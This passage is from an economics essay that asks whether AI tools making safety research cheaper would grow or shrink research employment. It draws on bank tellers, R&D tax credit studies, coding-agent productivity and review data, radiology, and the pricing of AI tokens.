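A bank's teller headcount is its number of branches times the average number of tellers per branch, just as safety headcount is the number of projects times the average number of people per project. The first American ATM opened at a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island in 1969. The country had about 100,000 ATMs by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015, according to *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (Conversable Economist, 2015). The machines took over much of the tellers' work. A withdrawal or deposit cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at the counter, according to *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026).

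The average branch went from 21 tellers to about 13, but the total number of tellers did not go into a long decline between 1970 and 2010. Oks quotes the MIT economist David Autor, who explained that ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. Tellers with less cash to count also spent more time selling credit cards, loans and investments. Oks calls this a classic case of the Jevons effect.

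Those figures imply a large rebound, but one of less than 100%. If tellers per branch fall from 21 to 13, banks need 62% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. Even a fall of exactly a third requires 50% more. Branches rose by only a little over 40%, so the number of tellers in urban branches would have dropped by roughly a tenth. Teller numbers may have held up because of growth outside the cities or in other years, but the two percentages people usually quote don't explain it.

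Autor also mentions that deregulation encouraged the new branches. American law had restricted where banks could open branches, and banks that had long wanted more could now open them. Some of these branches would have opened even if ATMs had not existed. The rise in branches is therefore an upper limit on the response to lower costs, which was probably smaller.

*Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reports that teller employment rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010. ATMs can have contributed little to any growth in the early 1970s, because there were hardly any. Oks counts 31 per million Americans in 1975 and 1,135 per million in 2000.

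### Mobile banking and self-service

After 2010, teller numbers fell. Oks blames the smartphone, since customers who could deposit cheques by phone camera had little reason to visit a branch. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, the US government's official profile of the occupation, also cites online banking and branch closures, and projects a further decline of 13% by 2035. Data USA's *Tellers*, which compiles public statistics, shows a fall of 38% in the ten years to 2024. The figures count different things, so readers can compare numbers within a row of this table but not safely between rows.

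| Source | What it counts | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan's Ford School | Teller jobs | Just under 300,000 (1970) | About 600,000 (2010) |
| Oks | Full-time tellers | 332,000 (2010) | 164,000 (2022) |
| Data USA | Teller workforce | 397,607 (2014) | 248,195 (2024) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Teller jobs | 339,200 (2025) | 294,500 (2035, projected) |

The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, said that there are more bank tellers now than when the ATM arrived. Oks says there are far fewer. Who is right depends on the starting date. The official count for 2025 is well below the 2010 peak but may be slightly above the 1970 number, though total American employment has more than doubled since then.

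His evidence that smartphones caused the fall is mostly timing. Teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007, which counts against the financial crisis as the main cause, and ATMs had been widespread for years. Bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and have since fallen by nearly 30%, mostly in wealthier areas, where customers took up digital banking sooner. This geographic pattern is the best support for his view, because a general squeeze on banks would not obviously hit rich areas hardest. He also cites Bank of America, which went from 288,000 employees in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018, but that total includes many people who never worked at a counter.

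Oks draws a general rule from this history. A machine that does some of a person's tasks inside an existing way of working rarely replaces the person, because someone still has to do the surrounding work. Jobs disappear when a new way of working makes the tasks unnecessary, as when mobile banking removed the need for branches that ATMs had left in place. If he is right, coding agents that speed up today's safety projects should eliminate few jobs, and the danger to jobs would come later, from a way of working that doesn't use human project teams.

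Telephone operators are a problem for this rule. According to Infostart, the US census counted 408,560 of them in 1970 and 306,360 in 1980, a fall of a quarter. Callers still used the same telephones to reach the same people, but automatic switching did the operators' main task. If automatic switching counts as a new way of working, it becomes hard to tell in advance which kind of change a new tool will bring. Bank tellers now raise the same doubt. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of tellers per branch to fall further because of improved ATMs and video kiosks, which let one teller serve several places. Banks could absorb such savings while they were adding branches, but now that branches are closing, the savings reduce the number of teller jobs.

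Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, gives a different account of what happened to tellers. In *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork*, a *New York Times* essay, Frey (2026) argues that their work moved from paid staff to customers. His older example is laundry. In many nineteenth-century cities, even families who cooked and sewed for themselves paid a laundress. Then they bought washing machines and did the laundry themselves. They also washed far more than before, including whole shirts instead of detachable collars and cuffs, and children's clothes every day instead of every week.

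In laundry, the weak claim came true without the strong one. Washing got easier and people did much more of it, but the paid occupation nearly vanished. Employment statistics missed the new work because it was unpaid. According to AI Directory's summary of his *Financial Times* column, Frey's test for a job is whether the customer can do without it, rather than whether a machine can do it.

### What carries over to safety research

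Safety research could easily become self-service within laboratories. Today a product team that wants to know whether its model deceives users may ask a safety team to find out. If an AI agent can build and run the test on request, the product team can do it alone. Safety testing might then grow several times over while fewer people do it full time. Frey warns that a tool answers the question someone asks, whereas an expert may point out the question they should have asked. A laboratory that tests its own models this way could miss faults it had not thought to look for. That would give safety researchers a strong argument for keeping their jobs, though managers might not accept it.

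Philanthropic funders and government institutes are less likely to start doing the research themselves. A foundation with a handful of grant-makers can't run its own research programme as easily as a person can do the washing, and it often pays outside groups because they are independent of the laboratories.

The older industries also had more time. Cotton employment grew for a century or more before it declined, and roughly forty years passed between the first American ATM and the lasting fall in teller numbers. Banks could staff new branches quickly because a new teller needed a high school diploma and about a month's training. Safety research has neither advantage. Africa's forecast for well-specified execution was a matter of months, and a senior researcher takes years to train.

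Cloth, cars and bank accounts had millions of buyers, and their number kept growing. Each buyer had a different price at which a second shirt or a first car became worth having, so every fall in price brought in more buyers. Safety research has few buyers, so their response to a lower price could be close to zero for years and then come all at once, in a single budget decision. An estimate of ε from consumer markets is therefore a poor guide to safety research, and could be too high or too low. Buyers of safety research can also decide together to expand the field before the price has finished falling, which cotton customers could not do.

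Changes in the law could matter as much as they did for bank branches. If governments required laboratories to test every model in more ways, or to pay outsiders for the tests, the number of projects would rise sharply, and the resulting hiring could be mistaken for a Jevons effect.

Such a misreading can last for years, as it did with bank tellers. Bessen made them a central example in a 2015 book, and in 2017 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, cited them as a reason to doubt that technology would destroy jobs. By then, the number of full-time tellers had been falling for several years. Branches per person had stopped growing in 2009, before teller numbers began to fall, and so provided an earlier warning. For safety research, the equivalent early sign would be buyers no longer adding projects as the cost of each one falls, even if their teams are still hiring.

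## How research spending responds when research becomes cheaper

In coal, cloth and banking, customers were growing richer or more numerous while prices fell, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from lower prices. Economists can isolate the effect of price more cleanly for research, because governments change the price of research by law. Most rich countries give companies tax relief on research and development (R&D) and often revise the terms. When a company qualifies for more relief than it did the year before, its research becomes cheaper while demand for its products stays the same.

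In a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not plan changes the price for some buyers but not others. *How Effective are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?* (1999) is a review of studies that use such events. In it, Hall and van Reenen point out that constant changes to the rules for these incentives make it hard for companies to plan, but may help econometricians by creating natural experiments.

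### How tax relief changes the price

Suppose a company pays 25% tax on its profits and spends £100 on a researcher's time. It deducts the £100 from its taxable profit, like any other expense, and saves £25 in tax. If the law lets it deduct £175 instead, it saves £43.75. The extra £18.75 saving makes research cheaper relative to everything else the company could buy. Britain's relief worked this way in the years the studies below cover. The United States, France and Japan instead subtract a percentage of research spending from the tax bill itself, which is a tax credit in the strict sense.

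Studies of tax relief measure company spending without subtracting the relief. A researcher on £60,000 appears in the accounts as £60,000 even if the government refunds part of it. If recorded spending rises by 10% after inflation, companies are using about 10% more researchers and materials, as long as real pay hasn't gone up. The spending elasticity in these studies is therefore close to an elasticity of quantity, and can be read as an estimate of ε.

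AI tools reduce the recorded cost of each project, so an elasticity (ε) of 1 would leave recorded research spending flat. In a tax study, by contrast, an ε of 1 means that recorded spending rises by 1% for each 1% cut in price. A reader who sees "an elasticity of 1" in both settings could easily think that buyers put new money into research in both.

### From weak responses to a dollar for a dollar

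The United States introduced its federal tax credit for research in 1981. Studies that used data up to 1983 found that companies barely responded, and many economists concluded that research spending wasn't sensitive to price. Hall and van Reenen found that later studies, with data from the whole decade, mostly put the elasticity at around 1. They think both sets of results are right, because the early credit gave companies only a weak incentive and companies took some years to adjust to it.

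The later studies imply that each dollar of tax the government gave up produced about a dollar of additional research. A study of Canadian companies, which received a different credit, found 98 cents. A company with a fixed research budget would respond this way, spending as much of its own money as before and putting the whole tax saving into research.

A tax credit also gives companies a reason to classify more of their spending as research. After the United States introduced its research tax credit, the share of spending that companies classified as qualifying research jumped within a year and then grew more slowly. Hall and van Reenen suspect that companies changed their accounting faster than they expanded their research, so part of the measured response may not have been new research.

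*Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen, 2000) compared yearly changes in the after-tax cost of research with changes in business-funded research spending in nine countries from 1979 to 1997. To avoid confusing tax changes with swings in the economy, it used the part of the cost that comes from tax law and excluded the part that comes from interest rates. A 10% fall in cost raised research spending by a little over 1% in the first year and by about 10% in the long run.

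Companies take many years to respond fully when research becomes cheaper. In the main estimate, 87% of any year's departure from the usual level of research carries over into the next year, so companies have made half of their eventual response after about five years and three-quarters after ten. Hall and van Reenen also expect slow adjustment, because research has large set-up costs that companies can't recover. If safety buyers adjusted at this pace, they would still be responding to the first coding agents when much better ones arrived.

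Individual countries varied a lot around the average:

| Country and year | Change in the cost of research | Change in research relative to output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, 1985 | −49% | +11% |
| Canada, 1983 | +37% | −12% |
| Spain, 1990 | −24% | +20% |

The price of research fell half as much in Spain as in Australia, but research spending rose almost twice as much in Spain. Bloom and colleagues' model predicted Australia's rise well, but it predicted a rise of only 6% in Spain.

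They also found some evidence that companies do less research at home when it becomes cheaper abroad, so part of the increase in one country may be research moved from another. Similarly, a safety funder's new programme could mostly draw researchers away from groups that another funder was supporting.

### British companies on either side of a line

The largest estimates come from a British reform. In August 2008 the government doubled the size limits below which a company could claim a more generous rate of research tax relief. The asset limit rose from €43m to €86m, so a company with €80m in assets could now claim the better rate, while a similar company with €90m usually could not.

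Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020), in *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?*, used a method called regression discontinuity to measure the jump in research spending at that line. They sorted companies by their assets in 2007, before there was much reason to adjust the accounts, and used 5,888 companies with between €61m and €111m. Companies just below and just above the line had done similar amounts of research before the reform. Afterwards, those just below it spent about £60,000 a year more on research than those just above it. Average spending before the reform was £74,000. The £60,000 difference understates the effect, because sales and staff numbers also decided who qualified. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues concluded that research more than doubled when its cost fell by about a fifth, which implies an ε of nearly 3.

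The response was not only relabelling, because companies just below the line also filed about 60% more patents, which the tax office did not ask for. Patents are closer than spending to a count of finished projects, so this is the best evidence that companies bought more research and not just more expensive research. A study that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite found that about 30% of the additional R&D in China was relabelling.

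Estimates of the elasticity vary. The first version of the paper, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2016), put it at about 2.6. The 2020 version ruled out anything under 1.1, and the published article, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023), gives 4.1. Guceri and Liu (2019) studied the same reform by comparing how companies' spending changed over time and got 1.6. The estimates may vary partly because few of the 5,888 companies do research. Only 259 reported any in the three years up to 2008, and 329 in the three years after.

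American estimates vary too. Chang (2012) estimated the elasticity at about 2.0 and argued that simpler comparisons are biased because states choose their own tax incentives.

### Why small companies respond and large ones don't

Studies of companies tend to find elasticities of between 1.5 and 4, while studies of countries find about 0.5 unless they allow for a long adjustment. In *How effective are R&D tax incentives?*, Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the gap. They used survey and tax records from 2000 to 2021 for about 35,000 companies a year in 19 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Confidentiality rules prevented them from pooling the records, so they sent the same computer program to each country and combined the results by industry and company size.

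This is partly because fewer than half of eligible companies claim the relief. A study that assumes they all do will underestimate how strongly the claimants respond. Correcting for this raised the estimated elasticity by about 60%, to roughly 1.

Company size explains most of the remaining difference. The elasticity was 1.3 for companies with 10 to 49 employees, 1.0 for those with 50 to 249, and 0.3 for larger ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It was essentially zero for companies that were both large and research-intensive. These make up only 6% of companies that do research but account for over half of the spending, so they have the most influence on any national total.

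Appelt and colleagues think a shortage of cash explains much of this. A small company may have good projects but no money for them, because a bank can't take researchers as security for a loan. They found that small companies responded more strongly than large ones in their spending on salaries and materials, but not on machinery and buildings, which a bank can seize. Companies in younger groups also responded more.

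AI laboratories are large and research-intensive, so they belong to the group that hardly reacted. But they are also young, and the estimates come mainly from established industries, so it would be pessimistic to assume no response at all. Small non-profit research groups look more like the companies that were short of cash. However, a tax refund gives a company new money, and some countries pay it even to companies that make a loss. A non-profit whose costs fall can do more with its existing grants, but it needs its donors to give more if it is to grow beyond that.

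### When the money goes into pay

Appelt and colleagues adjusted research spending for general inflation, but not for changes in researchers' pay. If competition for researchers raises their pay faster than other prices, some of the apparent growth in research reflects higher pay for the same people.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that a large share of extra government research spending goes to higher pay for scientists. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists rises slowly because training them takes years. Using American survey data on pay, he found that government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50%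 too high. That correction would reduce an elasticity of 1 to about 0.7 or 0.8.

Companies without government contracts had to match the higher wages, so public money also reduced private research. A comparison of British companies on either side of a cutoff does not capture this effect, because a few hundred companies can hire from the national pool without changing overall wages. If all the buyers of safety research expanded at once, they would hire from the same small pool, so the smaller estimates would be the better guide.

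The biggest recent test of how quickly a field can absorb money came when Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, from under $14bn in 1998 to about $27bn in 2003. Demand for research rose even though research had become more expensive. After adjusting for those higher costs, the budget grew by closer to two-thirds. Average grants also got larger, so the number of grants grew more slowly than the budget.

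Universities built laboratories and took on more trainees while the NIH's budget was growing, and applications kept rising after the growth stopped in 2003. The success rate for the NIH's main research grants fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. This hurt young scientists, because many who had trained during the boom were seeking their first grant as the odds got worse. The average researcher was already past 40 when they won a first major grant. The boom had drawn people into the field faster than it created permanent jobs for them. If AI safety recruited heavily during a burst of cheap projects, its junior staff could face the same shortage of permanent jobs.

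### DNA sequencing

Tax relief rarely changes the price of research by more than half, but one research input, DNA sequencing (the reading of genetic code), has become thousands of times cheaper. The US government's genome institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $9m in mid-2007 and under $600 in 2021.

Spending on sequencing rose even as the price fell. Revenue at Illumina, which came to dominate the market for sequencing machines, grew about twelvefold, from about $370m in 2007 to about $4.5bn in 2021. If its sales tracked the whole market and the price of a genome fell more than 15,000-fold, laboratories were buying nearly 200,000 times as much sequencing. That gives an ε of only about 1.3, because purchases had to rise more than 15,000-fold just to keep spending level. The true figure may be lower, since Illumina also took customers from older suppliers and part of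 its growth came from medical tests, for which demand was rising anyway.

It is harder to say whether this created research jobs, because employment statistics don't separate sequencing from the rest of biology. Machines took over most of the bench work that technicians had done on the first human genome, and laboratories hired people who could analyse the data. A biologist with cheap sequencing still needs samples, a question and someone to interpret the result, so cheaper sequencing may have raised demand for people who can interpret results. This would be a case of low σ, in which a cheaper input supports the jobs that complement it. AI tools differ because they can do a growing range of tasks, which may come to include interpretation.

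### From tax relief to AI tools

Tax relief lowers the cost of people and materials, and in many countries equipment too, so it gives a company no reason to use fewer people per project. Any ε above zero therefore means more research jobs, setting aside the effect on pay. AI tools mainly remove human hours, so an elasticity above 1 in a tax study does not show that they would increase research jobs. In the earlier example, ε had to exceed 2.1 for jobs to increase.

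The table applies the estimates to that example, in which buyers started with 1,000 researcher-months and the price of a project fell from $350,000 to $250,000.

| Estimate | ε | Researcher-months after the tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bloom and colleagues, first year | 0.14 | about 520 |
| Appelt and colleagues, large companies | 0.3 | about 550 |
| Bloom and colleagues, long run | about 1 | about 700 |
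| Appelt and colleagues, small companies | 1.3 | about 770 |
| Chang, United States | 2.0 | about 980 |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, published estimate | 4.1 | about 1,990 |

Headcount would double if research spending responded as strongly as it did at the British companies near the threshold. Under every other estimate it would fall, in most cases by between a quarter and a half. These figures apply if teams can't economise on compute.

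The studies also measure how companies respond when research becomes cheaper relative to their other inputs. Bloom and colleagues note that their estimate is, strictly, an elasticity of substitution, meaning how readily companies replace other inputs with research. Research was only about 2% of companies' costs, so they could expand it a lot by cutting other spending slightly. AI tools make a laboratory's product research cheaper too, so they give its managers less reason to move money to safety than a tax break for safety research alone would.

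Companies also do research to make money. When research gets cheaper, projects that would have lost money become profitable, and the profits can pay for more research. Hall and van Reenen expect companies to spend a tax credit first on the projects with the highest private return. By the same logic, a laboratory would expand the safety work that makes its models easier to sell, but not its research on remote dangers.

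A philanthropic funder earns nothing from the research it pays for, so its successful projects don't bring in money for more, though they may show that more are worth doing. Since the benefits go to everyone, the funder can value research that no company would fund. It may therefore have more good projects to fund than a company does, but to spend more on them it has to get more money from its donors or take it from its other causes.

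## Output and jobs where AI already does much of the work

AI tools, unlike tax relief, take over part of the work. Software developers, freelancers and scientists have now used them for long enough that economists can measure some of the effects. The important questions are whether output grew, whether useful results grew with it, and whether more people had jobs afterwards, but hardly any study covers all three.

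### Twice the code at one company

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests per engineer, and the company put no cap on their use of the tools. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it goes into the product.

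The average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests a month in April 2026 as in early 2025, up from 21.2 to 44.3. Some of that rise could have happened without AI, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues did not measure what the added code was worth to the company or its customers.

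The study wasn't about hiring, but pull requests rose 3.1-fold across the company and 2.09-fold per active developer, so the number of active developers must have grown by about half. Some of the additional developers were probably already on the payroll. Output rose most among managers, by about 86%, and He and colleagues think AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. A growing company would have hired some of the other additional developers anyway.

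The AI itself was cheap. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main coding tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. For that, each developer produced an extra 0.46 to 1.09 months of work, measured at the old pace, so each extra month of work cost roughly $800 to $1,900. The $5,000 assumed in the safety example above may be too high, but spending per pull request had risen more than tenfold in nine months and may have kept rising.

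### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much of the extra code written with AI tools reaches users. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not, using a sample of more than 100,000 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. Releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

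Demirer and colleagues argue that the human steps between writing code and publishing it limit how much extra code increases releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which is very low. Suppose a release needs code and other human work in equal shares, and developers produce 2.8 times as much code while the other work stays the same. At that elasticity, releases rise by about 24%, and even unlimited code would raise them by only 26%.

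This is the best evidence so far for the optimists. By the Hicks–Marshall condition, a σ of 0.25 is low enough that once teams use AI, further cuts in its price would raise headcount even on a fixed budget. But the estimate comes from a period when people still tested, packaged and published most software. σ will rise if agents learn to do those steps too.

The flat usage figures support the other side. Developers published more apps, but the total time users spent on apps didn't rise, and the average app had fewer users. If safety research followed the same pattern, laboratories and officials would receive more studies but act on about as many as before.

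In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said that 27% of the work they did with its model Claude would not have been done otherwise. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, so roughly a sixth of everything they did was additional. Much of it was exploratory, or was useful extras such as interactive dashboards that would previously have cost too much to build. These are employees' own estimates. The same people did both the old work and the new, so the survey supports only the weak claim. Anthropic was hiring quickly at the time, but its revenue was also growing quickly, so a shift in demand could explain the hiring.

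### Who checks the extra code

At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company closed the gap mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
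| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the growth in pull requests gives about a 1.7-fold rise in the number with a written human comment, only slightly more than the rise in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. People approved many more changes without comment, but the amount of careful human review depended on the number of reviewers.

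Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that both measures miss other defects and any long-term damage to the code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code closer to safety research, using public AI research and development code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50% before coding agents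 existed, and it later fell below 30%.

Whether cheap research preserves jobs in checking therefore depends partly on what buyers will accept. If a buyer of safety research insists that a person check every result, review hours rise with the number of projects. The software company didn't insist on this, and it had reason to feel safe without it, because a bad change usually causes a visible fault that someone can fix. But a flawed test that wrongly clears a model of deception may cause no visible fault for a long time.

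### More papers, the same scientists

Academic publishing is closer to safety research than software is, because it produces findings. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review. They used statistical traces in the text to estimate when each scientist began writing with AI. After that point, scientists' output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background.

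Useful results are harder to count than papers. Complex prose used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI help, it went with a lower chance of publication. Editors and reviewers therefore lost a rough guide to quality just as submissions were increasing. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Much of that growth comes from the boom in AI research, and no one knows how much comes from faster writing, but all of it adds to reviewers' work.

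Unlike weavers, who gained jobs as cloth output grew, scientists do not gain jobs by producing more papers. Universities decide on posts according to student numbers and grants, and reviewers usually work unpaid, so the same people write and review more. Similarly, if a philanthropic funder supports safety researchers through fellowships paid by the year, cheaper research would raise each fellow's output without changing the number of fellowships.

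### What clients still pay freelancers for

On Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers, clients decide for each job whether to pay a person. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared the work that clients post there with what people ask ChatGPT to do. The researchers work for Upwork and OpenAI, which both have an interest in the results.

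Job posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of all posts over the two years to early 2025. Writing of this kind made up 14.5% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations, so many clients were probably drafting their own blog posts and product descriptions. Frey described the same shift to self-service in laundry. Posts for video and animation, which people use ChatGPT for much less often, grew by about a third relative to the rest of the site. Of 63 categories of work, 43 fitted this pattern, losing share where ChatGPT use was high or gaining it where use was low. Six of the other 20 gained share despite heavy ChatGPT use.

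These are shares of posts, and a category can gain share while its number of jobs falls. Total posts also fell over the period in which Chin and colleagues tracked content writing. They don't report how many freelancers found work, so the study can't show whether employment rose or fell.

Posts that asked for AI skills or tools offered fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same category and month. They also combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before. If safety funders did the same and put the savings into larger studies instead of more studies, a count of projects would understate demand for researchers. The headcount formula would still work because it uses spending, not the number of projects.

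### Why the employment studies disagree

Studies of jobs across the whole American economy appear to contradict one another. Johnston and Makridis (2026), summarised in Klement on Investing's *Jevons’ Paradox seems alive and well*, report the most positive results. They used data from 2017 to 2024 to compare industries by how much AI could help with their workers' tasks. An increase of one standard deviation in this exposure, about the difference between the US Postal Service and an online retailer, was associated with 7% more output, 3.9% more employment and a 4.8% larger wage bill.

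Output per worker therefore rose by about 3%. If labour were the only cost and lower prices had caused all the growth, ε would be about 2.3. It is probably lower, because exposed industries such as software and finance may have been growing for other reasons.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared occupations instead. It scored each one by how well its tasks match what people do with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Occupations with high scores gained jobs and pay overall between 2019 and 2024. The paper also used Frey and Michael Osborne's 2017 forecast of which jobs computers would take over. Occupations they had placed at high or moderate risk did worse than those at low risk.

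Young workers have done badly in the same kinds of jobs. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their report, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", updated a 2025 study of payroll records called *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* The economists don't claim a general loss of jobs.

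All three results can be true at once. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, of whom 100 are under 26. If the young group shrinks by 19% and the rest grows by 3%, the occupation gains eight jobs. An industry can likewise grow while one occupation inside it shrinks. The studies also cover different periods. The first two end in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, and the Stanford update runs later. An exposed group can also fall behind its peers because the peers gained jobs, even if no one in the exposed group lost one.

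Critics of the Stanford study mostly dispute that AI caused the fall in jobs. Software firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. From 2022, American tax law also made companies spread the deduction for software development over several years, which made development more expensive. Ramp (2026), a corporate card company, notes that employment at software companies fell in 2024. That was before most of the AI spending by Ramp's customers, which has grown 13-fold since January 2025. The Budget Lab at Yale found in 2025 that the mix of occupations in America was changing only a little faster than in earlier periods, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

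The Stanford economists' original study had partly addressed this. The gap remained when they compared workers within the same firm, so general financial pressure on an employer can't explain it, and it remained when they left out technology firms. These results make it harder to attribute the whole gap to interest rates or the tax change. The study is weaker evidence on what would happen in a field as small as AI safety, where one funder's decision can outweigh any national trend.

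### Radiology and work that illness creates

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they do within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) describes a persistent shortage of radiologists. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US regulator has cleared, but some hospitals and imaging centres have backlogs of more than a month.

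Besides reading scans, radiologists compare what they see with the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is, tell other doctors what they found and sign the report. *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, argues that most jobs are bundles of tasks like this, and that AI can take over one task and leave the rest.

The Booth article attributes the demand for radiology partly to an ageing population, which is a demand shift rather than the Jevons effect people sometimes cite. Patients need scans because they are ill, and few would want one just because it had become cheaper. Such a shift can hide the effect of AI tools on jobs, as an example with invented figures shows. If AI cuts a radiologist's time per scan by a fifth, a hospital needs 25% more scans to keep the same staff busy. If ageing and new treatments raise the number of scans by 3% a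 year, that increase takes about seven and a half years. If the hospital also had a backlog to clear, nobody would lose a job in the meantime.

Some safety research resembles this. If a laboratory tests every new model for dangerous abilities, its workload depends on how many models it releases and how many dangers it tests for. If both rise quickly, the testing staff can grow even when ε is close to zero. But demand that comes from need can weaken, because it depends on how strong the duty to do the work is. Hospitals must read the scans they take, and a doctor has to sign the report, but in most places a laboratory can decide for itself how thoroughly to test a model.

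### Tokens and spending on AI

The clearest recent data on how buyers respond to prices come from the market for AI. AI companies charge business customers by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reported that Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, said in November 2026 that "Jevons paradox broke", because prices kept falling and customers had stopped spending more.

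Most of the press coverage relies on Ramp's own figures. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. Their spending on tokens jumped 42% in July but rose only 1.5% across August and September, according to UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September*. In October, the price fell another 21% and spending on AI rose 1.65%, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

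Customers must therefore have used more tokens. If the October figures cover the same purchases, customers bought about 29% more, which gives an ε of about 1.1. Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of AI models, allow the same calculation over longer periods. OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* gives OpenRouter's totals from January 2025 to September 2026. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), gives them for 2026 alone.

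| Data | Price per token | Tokens used | Spending | Implied ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenRouter, January 2025 to September 2026 | −82% | about 330-fold | about 60-fold | 3.4 |
| OpenRouter, 2026 to November | about −83% | 44-fold | 7.6-fold | 2.2 |
| Ramp, October 2026 | −21% | about +29% | +1.65% | 1.1 |

OpenRouter's estimate of the elasticity also fell, to 1.6 in the third quarter of 2026 and 1.2 in the fourth. OpenRouter says demand is still strong but buyers have learned to use AI more efficiently. Glyman's remark is right in a narrow sense. If tokens got cheaper because each one takes less computing, flat spending means customers are using about as much computing as before, which is just short of a full Jevons effect. Token use is still rising fast.

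The implied ε in each row probably overstates the response to price, since the models also improved and new customers arrived. The average price also falls when buyers switch to a cheaper model, even if no seller changes a price. Fortune (2026) reported from Ramp's data that the share of tokens going to the most advanced models dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed ones of comparable ability, so buyers can save a lot by switching.

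A seller's growth after a price cut can also overstate the growth in total demand. When OpenAI discounted two of its models, their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, but about three-quarters of that gain came from other companies' models, according to *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. A safety group that uses AI to offer cheaper studies might likewise win many more commissions by taking them from other groups.

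Like safety research, the market has few important buyers. Ramp found that 1% of the businesses among its customers provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the group. The median firm in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm overall spends about $16. Many firms have also begun to cap what each employee may spend. A buyer at its cap has a fixed budget, which by itself would push ε towards 1.

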